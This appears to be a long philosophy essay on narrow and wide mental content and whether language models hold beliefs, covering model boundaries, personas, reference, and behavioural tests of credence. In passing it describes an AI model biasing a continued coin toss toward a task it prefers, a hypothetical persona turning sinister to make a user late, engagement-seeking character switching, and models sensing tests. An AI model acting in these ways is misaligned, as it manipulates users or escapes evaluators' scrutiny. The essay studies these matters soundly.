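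Defenders of narrow content usually allow that the same content can be true for one person and false for another, as with "I am hungry." Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply with a character called Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats itself endlessly. She has the same thought at different times, and it is true at some of them and false at others. To answer the proposal that truth is also relative to times, they introduce Mirror Man, whose left and right halves are mirror images. On one side he sees a human being, on the other a perfect wax figure, and about each he thinks, "That is human." The two thoughts are alike from the inside and occur in the same person at the same time, so any narrow content that belongs to one also belongs to the other, but only one is true.

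Reviewers disagree about how much this shows. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the book's arguments are irrelevant because it fails to distinguish thoughts that involve words like "I" from those that do not. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also finds the book's framework unsuitable, but thinks a more traditional one would strengthen the case against narrow content. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, complains that the book largely neglects the use of content to explain and predict behaviour. He adds that the example assumes each thought is a separate item with its own place in the head, which philosophers such as Stalnaker deny.

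Jerzak's complaint matters most for a functional specification. Mirror Man's halves match, so if he waves to the human being with one hand, he waves to the wax figure with the other. Attributing the same content to both thoughts correctly predicts both waves.

The inference clause is harder to defend. Suppose that Mirror Man also thinks, of the figure on each side, "If that is human, it can talk." He ought to combine the two thoughts about the figure on his left, but not a thought about the left-hand figure with one about the right-hand figure. Their contents alone don't determine which thoughts belong together. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne discuss, with some reservations, a possible remedy for a similar problem. If four identical balls sit at the corners of a square, with A joined to B and C joined to D, each ball fits the same description, since each is joined to exactly one other. But A is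 joined to B and not to C. Similarly, a specification could include the connections between thoughts as well as their contents. It would remain narrow, because those connections are inside the head.

### Narrow mechanisms and wide abilities

Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, argues that psychology can have narrow states without narrow contents. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision, which describes parts of the visual system by the mathematical functions they compute. One early stage applies a particular filter to the image, and it would compute the same function in any surroundings. Researchers then add an interpretation, which pairs some of the system's states with things outside it, such as the depth and slant of surfaces, because the two vary together in normal surroundings. Without the interpretation, we would know what the system computes but not why computing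 it amounts to seeing. If light travelled along bent paths, the same device would do the same calculation without detecting depth.

Egan adapts a thought experiment by Martin Davies to show how much narrow classification leaves out. The "visex" is a part of the visual system that works out depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's hearing system has a physically identical part, the "audex", which works out certain properties of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would behave any differently. Egan concludes that they are the same mechanism, although one represents depth and the other represents sounds. Her general argument for narrow classification is that a theory covers more cases the less it assumes about a mechanism's surroundings.

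Egan and Doyle have different kinds of generality in mind, so this only apparently contradicts Doyle's finding that narrowness destroyed generality. Egan's theory covers one kind of mechanism in many surroundings. Doyle wanted clauses that cover systems with the same beliefs and desires but different kinds of mechanism, as a functional definition of belief must.

Christopher Peacocke objected that if psychology only explains how one meaningless state leads to another, it never explains why anyone has a belief about the world. Egan replies that states about the world can have causes that are not themselves defined by the world, and that we should hope they do if we want to explain meaning at all. Her view also removes the problem of outputs, because we can explain why the robot opened the drawer by its narrow inner workings together with facts about the drawer, without redescribing the action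 as a set of signals.

The narrowness requirement implies that no computational state is essentially about anything. Egan accepts that the states of a visual system might happen to match movements of the stock market. She denies that they represent the stock market because they have no causal connection to it and because the theory is meant to explain sight. The content of a state therefore depends partly on which ability we want to explain. On this view, someone who understood every computation in a network would still have to look at its surroundings, and choose which of its abilities to explain, before crediting it with a belief that the pills are in the drawer.

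### Roles that extend into the world

A functionalist can also abandon strict narrowness. Lewis's specification was never strictly narrow, since its old terms included words for rain and limbs. Burge argues that we can classify causes by their relations to other things even though causes act locally. A heart and an organ for pumping waste might be so alike that a surgeon could exchange them, yet it is reasonable to distinguish them by what they normally do. Even Fodor came to accept that some external relations, such as those that make something a planet, affect what a thing can do.

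Wide roles make the outputs actions again, and they still give the right result for the nursing robot, provided the means clause mentions its belief about the pills rather than the facts. But wide contents alone are too crude for rationalising clauses. Saul Kripke's example is Pierre, who grows up in France and comes to believe what he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and concludes that "London is not pretty", without ever realising that London is the city he calls Londres. In terms of wide content, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, although he has not reasoned badly. If he wants to live in a pretty city, he may try to leave London for Londres. A clause can make sense of this only if it distinguishes his two ways of thinking about the city.

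Wide content can also be missing. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, considers someone who hallucinates a cat and thinks, "That cat is lost." Some philosophers hold that a thought of this kind includes the object it is about, so there is no such thought if there is no cat. But this person may still go next door to ask who owns the cat, and something in their mind must explain why. Carruthers argues against assuming that a thought exists only if we can state its content after the word "that".

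A specification of belief and desire therefore seems to need both narrow and wide contents. Narrow contents, or something close to them, explain why Pierre packs and why the man knocks on his neighbour's door. Wide contents describe what agents achieve and which things their thoughts are about. For example, two identical robots in identical wards would reach for their drawers at the same moment and for the same narrow reasons, but would be looking for different patients' pills.

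## Where a language model ends and what its states are about

A nursing robot's casing makes it easy to tell which states are inside it, but a language model has no casing. The same weights may be running in several data centres at once, on thousands of unrelated texts, and the company that runs them may add memory files and tools. We have to decide where the system ends before we can tell whether a description of it is narrow.

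Suppose a woman tells a travel chatbot that her flight leaves at nine on Friday. Ten messages later she asks when to set off, and the chatbot works back from nine and suggests six. Something seems to be playing the role of a belief that the flight leaves at nine. Whether it is inside the system depends on which system we mean:

| Boundary | What lies inside it | Where the flight time is |
|---|---|---|
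| Weights | The numbers that training fixed | Outside: it arrives as input and changes none of the weights |
| Instance | The weights running on one text, with their activations | Inside, while the same model continues the conversation |
| Thread | One conversation, whichever models continue it | Inside, even if the company switches models halfway |
| Persona | The character that is replying, such as a helpful assistant | Inside on some accounts, while that character lasts |
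| Agent | A model with its memory files and tools | Inside even after the conversation ends, if the program saved a note |

Congdon finds the search for the right candidate interesting but thinks it reaches a dead end. Still, the choice matters for a functional definition because Doyle's means clause applies only when the same agent has both the belief and the desire. Suppose one instance has read that a meeting is on Tuesday, and another, in a different conversation, has the task of booking a room for it. If we attributed both attitudes to the weights, the clause would predict a booking for Tuesday, but none follows because nothing passes between the conversations. The specification therefore gives us a reason to draw an agent's boundaries around attitudes that can combine.

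### Models, hardware and conversations

Chalmers argues that what we talk to is a thread, which is something virtual. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons before arguing for a different view. Chalmers rules out the model because it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. He rules out the hardware because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, each of which also handles other people's conversations. He has compared the thread to an online shopping basket, which is real and keeps its contents although no single machine holds it.

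Instances and threads are both virtual in this sense. They differ only when a company switches models during a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers counts the whole thread as one quasi-agent, because each model takes over the conversation from the previous one. He draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which people have separate memories at work and at home.

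The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion and denies that anything mind-like lasts through a conversation. A network makes a complete pass through its layers for every token. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one pass to the next, whereas people carry memories, plans and character from moment to moment.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks how attention works. When the network processes a token, each attention mechanism stores two lists of numbers: a value, which holds the information available at that point, and a key, which indexes it. At later tokens the network compares a query with the stored keys and draws on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the calculation at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links (8 attention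 heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of this information resembles a plan. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A feature for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote any of its line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The amount of stored information doesn't refute Birch, since a server can rebuild all of it from the transcript and the weights, as routinely happens when companies move a conversation to another machine. But the rhyme shows that the transcript and the weights together can determine something that nobody could find by reading the transcript. The feature appears before the words it helps to produce and steers the choice of those words over many passes, which is a large part of what an intention does.

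A model that takes over a conversation cannot use its predecessor's keys and values, because they work only with the network that computed them. It has to process the transcript from the beginning. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch just after "His hunger", where the new model might continue with "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that a conversation with two models contains two minds, one after the other.

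For a functionalist, whether an attitude survives the change of model could depend on the attitude. The new model would use the flight time in the transcript much as the old one did, so the belief about the flight time would keep its role. The old model's unwritten plan for a rhyme might not survive. A thread is therefore a plausible bearer of attitudes whose content is in the text, but a poor bearer of other attitudes.

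### How reasoning separates instances

Instances of one model can also come to differ through their own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, neither among the strongest models now available. They used 30 cases from each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

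For each case, Smolin and Wilder had the model reason about how likely the answer was, without having to state a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five separate times after each one. This gave 25 probabilities per case and 750 for each model in each domain. Which reasoning an instance had followed typically explained about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case, so answers that followed the same reasoning tended to be more alike than answers that followed different reasoning, but they still varied.

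This share of the variation within a case doesn't show how large the variation was. If all 25 answers lay between 0.28 and 0.32, the reasoning could still explain half the differences among them. In a more direct test of how much the differences matter, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with 16 questions, three about probabilities and 13 about decisions. They then used the answers about probabilities to predict the decisions, and vice versa. Predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value, so instances of one model tend to have similar opinions.

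The experiment alone doesn't settle where to draw the boundary. If the system is the weights, each piece of reasoning is an output that then becomes an input, and the model has responded differently to different inputs, whereas if the system is the instance, it has formed a view. Treating the instance as the system is more useful for predicting what that instance will do next. Treating the weights as the system is useful for estimating what the model will do in a new conversation. In either case, one answer from one instance is weak evidence of what "the model" thinks.

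### The character and its author

People who talk to Claude or ChatGPT meet a character with a recognisable manner and values. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this character by how developers train language models. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a network has to model the people in them. For example, if a story begins with Linda asking a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, a good prediction is that he writes a lukewarm one. On this account, later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it. Marks and colleagues think it may be risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as we can say what Linda believes.

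The distinction matters whenever a model gets something wrong. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may believe it too, or may know better and want the character to be mistaken. Similarly, a chatbot could make the same false statement because of a gap in what the network has learned, or because the network stored the right answer but produced a character who gets it wrong.

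Beckmann and Butlin use research on personas to propose two further bearers of belief. In one study, researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded their average activations in each. For Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the roles, although its activations have thousands of dimensions. For the other two models, it took eight and 19. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles like librarian and teacher to roles like ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this space has a few stable regions, each of which is a persona, but the evidence for separate regions is still weak.

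Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether a persona persists through stored activations. After a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious, they left the text unchanged but moved the keys and values stored during the model's own replies slightly towards the assistant end of the main dimension. They then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change, and a language model every time with it. The test covered only one model and one conversation, but it suggests that an instance uses its earlier activations to stay in character.

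On one of Beckmann and Butlin's two proposals, a new mind begins whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On the other, each persona in a model is one mind, active in every conversation where that persona appears. The example of the woman's flight is a problem for both. If the travel chatbot drifted into a sinister persona, the new character would still have access to the flight time and could use it to make her late. It would then be combining information she gave earlier with a desire that did not exist when she gave it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the first proposal has a drawback, since a new mind would start out connected to another's past. The case looks more like one believer whose desires have changed, though some research suggests that a persona can also affect which claims a network represents as true.

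The other proposal implies that one mind can believe contradictory things, since two users may tell the same persona different stories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. But a person's earlier beliefs can influence later ones through memory, whereas separate conversations do not influence each other. The same obstacle prevented us from attributing both the meeting and the booking to the weights.

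### Whether a character's beliefs belong to anything real

An author can write about a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. *Fictionalism about Personas* applies this thought to language models. It distinguishes three views. On realism, the model actually has the persona's mental states; on simulationism, the model simulates the persona; and on fictionalism, the persona is a fictional character that the model generates. The paper argues that realism cannot explain how training would produce these mental states, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions. Fictionalism is supposed to explain why it is useful to talk about a chatbot's beliefs without facing either problem. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already explained our interactions with chatbots as make-believe.

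A case from *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) supports caution about attributing minds to characters. Callum and Roberta are playing a game in which he plays Cadenza and she plays the Queen. We can predict their moves by attributing beliefs and desires to Cadenza and the Queen. But we can predict them equally well from the beliefs and desires of the players, who want to keep up the pretence and have beliefs about their characters. The explanation that attributes minds only to the players is also better than the one that adds minds for the characters, because it still works outside the game.

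It is much less clear that a chatbot has a player whose attitudes could replace the character's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent, nicknamed a shoggoth after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network has no goals of its own and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. In between, a network rewarded in training for keeping users engaged might learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention, although none of the characters had that goal.

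Marks and colleagues report some evidence on each side but do not think it settles much. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. An agent hiding behind the Assistant might have shown goals of its own there. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message, not reply to it. The message described a coin toss that would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In the example they give, the model made the coin land on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Across many variations, the version without later training usually gave each side about 50%. The later training had therefore produced a preference that also affects text outside the Assistant's own lines.

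The fictionalist's comparison is weakest where the character can act. Hamlet can't injure anyone in the audience, but if the Assistant decides to delete a file and has access to the computer, it can delete a real file. Suppose the network represents the Assistant as wanting more disk space and as believing that deletion would provide it. If these representations together cause the deletion, they fit Doyle's means clause. A functionalist then has good reason to count them as a desire and a belief of the running system, even if the network formed them by modelling a character. The fictionalist could reply that an actor who plays a thief and really takes the money acts on an actor's reasons, not a thief's. But this reply assumes that the network, like the actor, has reasons of its own, and so it attributes attitudes to the network.

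### When memory is a file

Adding a memory file moves the boundary again. Suppose the travel chatbot saves the note "Flight Friday, 9:00", and a new instance reads it the next day. If someone had changed the note to 11:00 overnight, the new instance would advise the woman to leave too late. The same edit counts as giving the system false evidence if we draw the boundary around the instance, but as tampering with one of its beliefs if we draw it around the agent and its files.

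In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can hold some of the beliefs of a man with memory loss if he always consults and trusts it. The same test would count a chatbot's saved note as a belief if new instances routinely read it and act on it without checking. If they checked it before relying on it, the note would only be evidence. By this test, how instances use the note matters more than where it is stored, and a belief can outlast every instance that has used it.

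### Whether text can connect a system to the world

Locating a belief does not tell us what it is about. The travel chatbot has never seen an aeroplane. Goldstein and Levinstein pose the challenge of how a model that receives only strings of text, without perception or feedback from movement, can understand prompts about the external world.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known version of this objection in 2020. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages by cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies and begins to impersonate her. It manages small talk, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, it can reply only with vague enthusiasm. Language models now give detailed advice about building things, so the octopus example understates what they can do. The objection still applies, because it concerns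 what connects the advice to coconuts rather than how good the advice is.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes from relations among concepts, and that models clearly represent these relations. But Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that the same relations can hold in places that contain different things.

Another reply is that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training data. Lederman and Mahowald start with a photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564", which is about Shakespeare even if the page blew into the machine, because the copy has the right causal connection to words that somebody wrote. A program that picked single words at random from a library might also copy "Shakespeare", but a sentence it assembled would be no more meaningful than one the wind had blown into the sand. A slightly better program, which replaces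 names in real sentences, might print "Plato was born in 1564." This new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure that makes the original make sense. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models also preserve whatever makes text intelligible, so the models' new sentences can inherit meaning too.

This account covers most of what models write, but it does not show that they have beliefs. A photocopier can produce text that refers to Shakespeare without believing anything. To apply the account to beliefs, we have to combine it with a functional role. The chatbot's state is a belief about a departure time because of how the chatbot uses "nine on Friday" in planning, and it is about the woman's flight rather than someone else's because it is connected to her message.

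Suppose that Lucy has learned from an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen infer that a language model could also refer to Peano by picking up his name from a community that uses it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person got the name from other people but is not using it to talk about the emperor.

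They also argue that intentions settle what ambiguous sentences mean. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she means the animal, she has said something false even if everyone else can see a cricket bat there. They claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way in both cases. That is true only when the word enters the network. Attention then changes the numbers that represent "bat", so they differ depending on whether the word follows "cricket" or "vampire".

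On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, a speaker has an implicit intention to communicate a thought if that thought explains what she says. The intention need not be conscious or elaborate. They deny that models meet even this condition, because training teaches them only how likely tokens are to occur together. This argument resembles the redescription fallacy, since how a network learned does not settle which internal states it uses. The "rabbit" feature explains some of Claude's words in roughly the way this account requires, but it is only modest evidence against them, because a plan to end a line with the word "rabbit" need not be a plan to say anything about rabbits.

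### What training selects and what new names refer to

Papineau holds that learning can give a state a purpose, and that this purpose fixes what the state is about. If he is right, training might also connect a network's states to the world directly. Training preserves internal states that improve prediction. If it preserved a state because that state helped predict text about Paris, the state may be about Paris.

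Pre-training rewards a network for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If most writers repeated a myth about Paris, a state that tracked the myth would help the network predict text better than one that tracked the city. Selection during pre-training therefore leaves it unclear whether the state is about Paris or about what people say about Paris. Later training can sometimes separate the two. For example, if an automatic check runs a program the model has written and rewards the model only if the program works, predicting what people would say about the program does not help.

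New names are a further test, because no earlier use can supply their reference. Lederman and Mahowald's clearest case is a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts and describes the picture using the names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions could still explain the reference:

- The intentions of people who rate answers during training do not seem necessary, since models without that training can probably do the task too.
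- The model's makers might intend its words to refer, as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to stand for temperatures nobody has thought about. But a team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its words would seem no less meaningful.
- The user might intend the names to refer to parts of the picture, but the request could have come from a random text generator.
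- Readers might supply the reference by how they understand the names.

They find the last suggestion the most promising but too generous. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days, English speakers could learn about the next day's weather from the croak, but it still would not be the English word. Crediting the model with an intention to name the parts would avoid these problems. This is a good explanation if the model goes on to use each name consistently for the same part, because the name then has a stable role in what the model does. The case for an intention therefore depends on that role, not on the new name alone.

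### Two runs with the same text

In a hypothetical example, an office manager asks an assistant to email an invoice to Priya Shah. The assistant uses its mail tool, which returns the line "Message 4417 accepted". In a live run, the tool is a real mail server, and the invoice goes to a real Priya Shah. In a test run, the tool is a simulation, and the testers have invented the manager, the invoice and Priya. The weights and every character of the text are the same in both runs.

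| Attribution | Live run | Test run | Must the runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that the message has gone | 0.97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Credence that this is a test | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Desire that the person named in the request gets the invoice | Present | Present | Yes |
| Whether the belief that the message has gone is true | True | False | No |
| Whether the assistant has emailed anyone | It has | It has not | No |
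| Whom its belief about "Priya" concerns | A real person | Nobody | No |

The numbers are invented, but the top three rows must agree if we take the attitudes narrowly and draw the boundary around the instance. The weights and the text determine the activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so nothing inside one instance could make it more confident than the other. If the assistant suspects a test in one run, it must also suspect one in the other, even though only one of the runs is a test.

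Once we have the text, only the attributions in the top three rows can help predict a given run's next output. Both runs assign the same probabilities to the next token, though they may pick different tokens by chance, so learning that the mail server is real would not improve the prediction. It would help an observer who had not seen the text, because a real server and a simulation tend to return different things. It would also help predict what happens later. The real Priya may write back that she has already paid, for example, while the simulation may return nothing. The texts would then differ, and the assistant's beliefs might differ too.

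If we draw the boundary around the agent and its tools, one system contains the mail server and the other contains the simulation. The two systems are then no longer duplicates, and even a strictly narrow description could distinguish them. The assistant would still produce its next token with the same probabilities in both. Testers can therefore treat the simulated run as excellent evidence of how the live assistant responds to this text, but as evidence of what it will do over a whole day only if the simulation keeps returning what the world would have returned.

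## Testing the specification from behaviour alone

Testers who watch an assistant at work see what it does and have to infer from that what it believes and wants. This is difficult because every choice depends on both. The woman with the umbrella carries it if her credence in rain is 0.3 and carrying it is worth 8 to her. She also carries it if her credence in rain is only 0.1 and carrying it hardly bothers her, so that it is worth 9.5, because leaving it is then worth 10 × 0.9 = 9. A neighbour who sees her with the umbrella cannot tell whether she is fairly worried about rain or just doesn't mind carrying things.

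We could separate the two explanations by giving her another choice, a bet that wins 4 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.3 the bet is worth (0.3 × 4) − (0.7 × 1) = 0.5, so she should take it. At 0.1 it is worth (0.1 × 4) − (0.9 × 1) = −0.5, so she should refuse. But the test works only if we know what the stakes are worth to her. Suppose she needs taxi money on wet days, so winnings are worth three times as much to her then. Even at a credence of 0.1, the bet is now worth (0.1 × 12) − (0.9 × 1) = 0.3, and she should take it.

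### What representation theorems prove

Frank Ramsey, whose way of rewriting theories Lewis borrowed, also worked out in 1926 how to measure credences and utilities without knowing either beforehand. Suppose the woman prefers a good prize to a poor one, and cares how a coin lands only because of the prize she gets. If she is indifferent between "good prize on heads, poor prize on tails" and the reverse, her credence in heads must be a half. We can then set the utility of the good prize at 1 and the poor prize at 0. Anything she finds exactly as attractive as the coin gamble has a utility of 0.5, and we can use further gambles to fill in the rest of the scale. To measure her credence in rain, we offer her the good prize if it rains and the poor one if it doesn't, and look for something she finds exactly as attractive as that gamble. If that thing has a utility of 0.3, so does the gamble, and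 her credence in rain is 0.3.

Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. It concerns an agent's preferences among acts, where an act settles what the agent gets in each possible state of the world. The preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two acts the agent prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so an agent who prefers a to b and b to c prefers a to c. And if two acts have the same result on dry days, the agent's preference between them must depend only on their results on wet days. Savage proved that if the preferences meet these and some more technical conditions, there is exactly one set of credences, and one set of utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Philosophers call results of this kind representation theorems.

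The claim that there is exactly one set of credences depends on an assumption like the one about taxi money, namely that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather. Without it, we can always redescribe the agent. Take someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain. A rival description puts her credence at 0.1, multiplies the utility of everything that happens in the rain by 3, and multiplies the utility of everything that happens in the dry by 7/9. Since 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7, every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions. In general, for any positive numbers k(s) that leave the new credences adding up to 1,

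Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s) = Σ [Cr(s) × k(s)] × [U(a, s) / k(s)]

We could not tell the two descriptions apart by offering bets. With people and small sums of money, we can usually ignore the rival description because we know roughly how much money is worth to them when it rains. But nobody knows whether the points an experimenter offers a language model are worth anything to it.

Savage's theorem also requires perfectly consistent preferences among far more acts than anyone could offer, and nobody's preferences are perfectly consistent. Even for an agent that met every condition, the theorem would establish only that expected utility describes its choices. That might satisfy an interpretationist, but not a functionalist who requires beliefs and desires to cause the choices, because Block's lookup table could hold a perfectly consistent set of answers.

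### Agents that may be making mistakes

Representation theorems assume that the agent is rational. Inferring preferences from behaviour is much harder if the agent might be acting badly by its own standards, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They had in mind programs that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's good sense, biases and blunders. They then make the observer's task easier by assuming that it already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

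The observer still cannot work out the reward function. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores rewards and produces that behaviour.

It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the description, and argue that this makes things no better. Three very simple descriptions fit any behaviour whatever:

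- The agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does.
- In each situation the agent wants to do precisely what it does there, and it does what it wants.
- In each situation the agent wants to do anything except what it does there, and it always does what it wants least.

A sensible account of a human being, with lasting goals and particular weaknesses, will probably be longer than any of these. Reversing both the planner and all the goals gives another account of about the same length that predicts the same behaviour. For example, a woman who wants to stay dry and is good at it behaves just like a woman who wants to get soaked and is very bad at it.

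The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that this matters in practice, because it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agrees about Kasparov but adds that he himself has tried to lose to his young daughter at chess without making it obvious, and failed. The same explanation seems ridiculous for Kasparov and touching for Armstrong because of what we already assume about world champions and fathers. Armstrong calls these normative assumptions, and we could not learn them from watching chess, however much we watched.

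A functional definition already includes some normative assumptions. Under Doyle's choice clause, a state that regularly makes an agent do the opposite of p is not a desire for p. We therefore don't need evidence to rule out the hypothesis that the woman longs to be soaked, because none of her states has the role of that desire. Lewis's demand for a modicum of rationality places a similar constraint on whole systems of attitudes. The description of the agent as wanting nothing is also false if some of its states fill the role of desire.

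The definition has more trouble with an agent that wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing, since it obeys the choice clause perfectly. This description is flawed because we cannot use it to predict anything. If we think the woman wants to stay dry, we expect her to shelter under a bridge in a downpour, but we could not predict that if we knew only that she wanted to carry an umbrella at eight on Tuesday. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot use this objection, because it already knows all the agent's behaviour and has nothing left to predict. People who study language models never know all of a model's behaviour, so they can test whether attributing a belief helps them predict answers they have not yet seen.

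### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder designed their main experiment, published in September 2026, around that question. They used the same three subjects as in their study of how instances diverge (kidney disease, the game of Werewolf and the results of social science experiments), with 500 cases in each. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. In three of them, the model had to say how likely something was, such as the patient having kidney disease, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. In the other 13, it had to make a decision.

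One of the decisions was plain: should this patient have a screening test? The remaining 12 came in matched sets of three, which put the same problem in different words. This is one such set:

| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 if not |

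If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs, so all three instructions call for a yes above 20% and a no below it. Smolin and Wilder repeated the set with 2, 9 and 19 in place of 4, which moves the threshold to 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case, to serve as the model's degree of belief. The probabilities that the model stated had to scatter around z, and the chance of a yes to each decision had to rise with z according to

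logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Each decision has its own α and β. Together they fix the value of z at which yes becomes likelier than no, and β fixes how sharp the change is.

Without a restriction such as requiring β to be positive, any model would pass the test. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³ = 8,192 different patterns, so we could let 0.0001 stand for one pattern, 0.0002 for the next, and so on. A single number would then describe whatever the model did, and it would have nothing to do with belief. If β is positive, the chance of a yes has to rise with z, so the number must put the cases in order. If a model tends to screen Ann but not Bob under one wording, and Bob but not Ann under another, no ordering of Ann and Bob predicts both results. A model that often behaved like this would fail the test.

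Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on some of the cases. On fresh cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The results were much worse for weaker models.

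A harder version of the test based its predictions on two of the three framings and checked them on the third. Another did the same with the three subjects, and a final version changed the framing and the subject at once. For the best models, the predictions stayed highly accurate in every version. An observer who had seen such a model make decisions only about werewolves and social experiments could predict fairly well which bets it would take on kidney disease. This is hard to explain if each type of question merely triggers its own verbal habit. It is also a reason to reject the description of the model as an agent that wants only to do whatever it does, since no one could have used that description to predict the new bets.

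Further checks support the same conclusion. A second number for each case could have captured some other influence on the decisions, but adding one hardly improved the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of z. The strongest model also switched from no to yes close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often had a higher confidence threshold for taking a bet than for making an equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, because risk aversion would have the same effect. They suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that influence their answers but are less exact than probabilities.

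This is the best behavioural evidence so far that something in capable models plays part of the role of credence, but it covers a narrow range of situations. Each problem was a single decision about a yes-or-no matter, and nothing the model did affected a later choice. The instructions also stated the payoffs, which avoids the problem of the taxi money. A model can follow such instructions without caring about patients or points, so the experiment provides little evidence about desire. Block's table could also pass if its programmers had filled it in sensibly. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

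### Saying one thing and betting another

Earlier experiments had suggested that models do not act on the probabilities they state. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experimenters asked each model for the probability of various future events, then gave it $100 to bet on the same events at the odds of a real forecasting site. The models bet on the side their stated probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, whichever way the experimenters measured confidence. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Yet each model's bets were quite consistent with one another, mostly staying on the same sides when the experimenters changed the formula for how much the winnings were worth.

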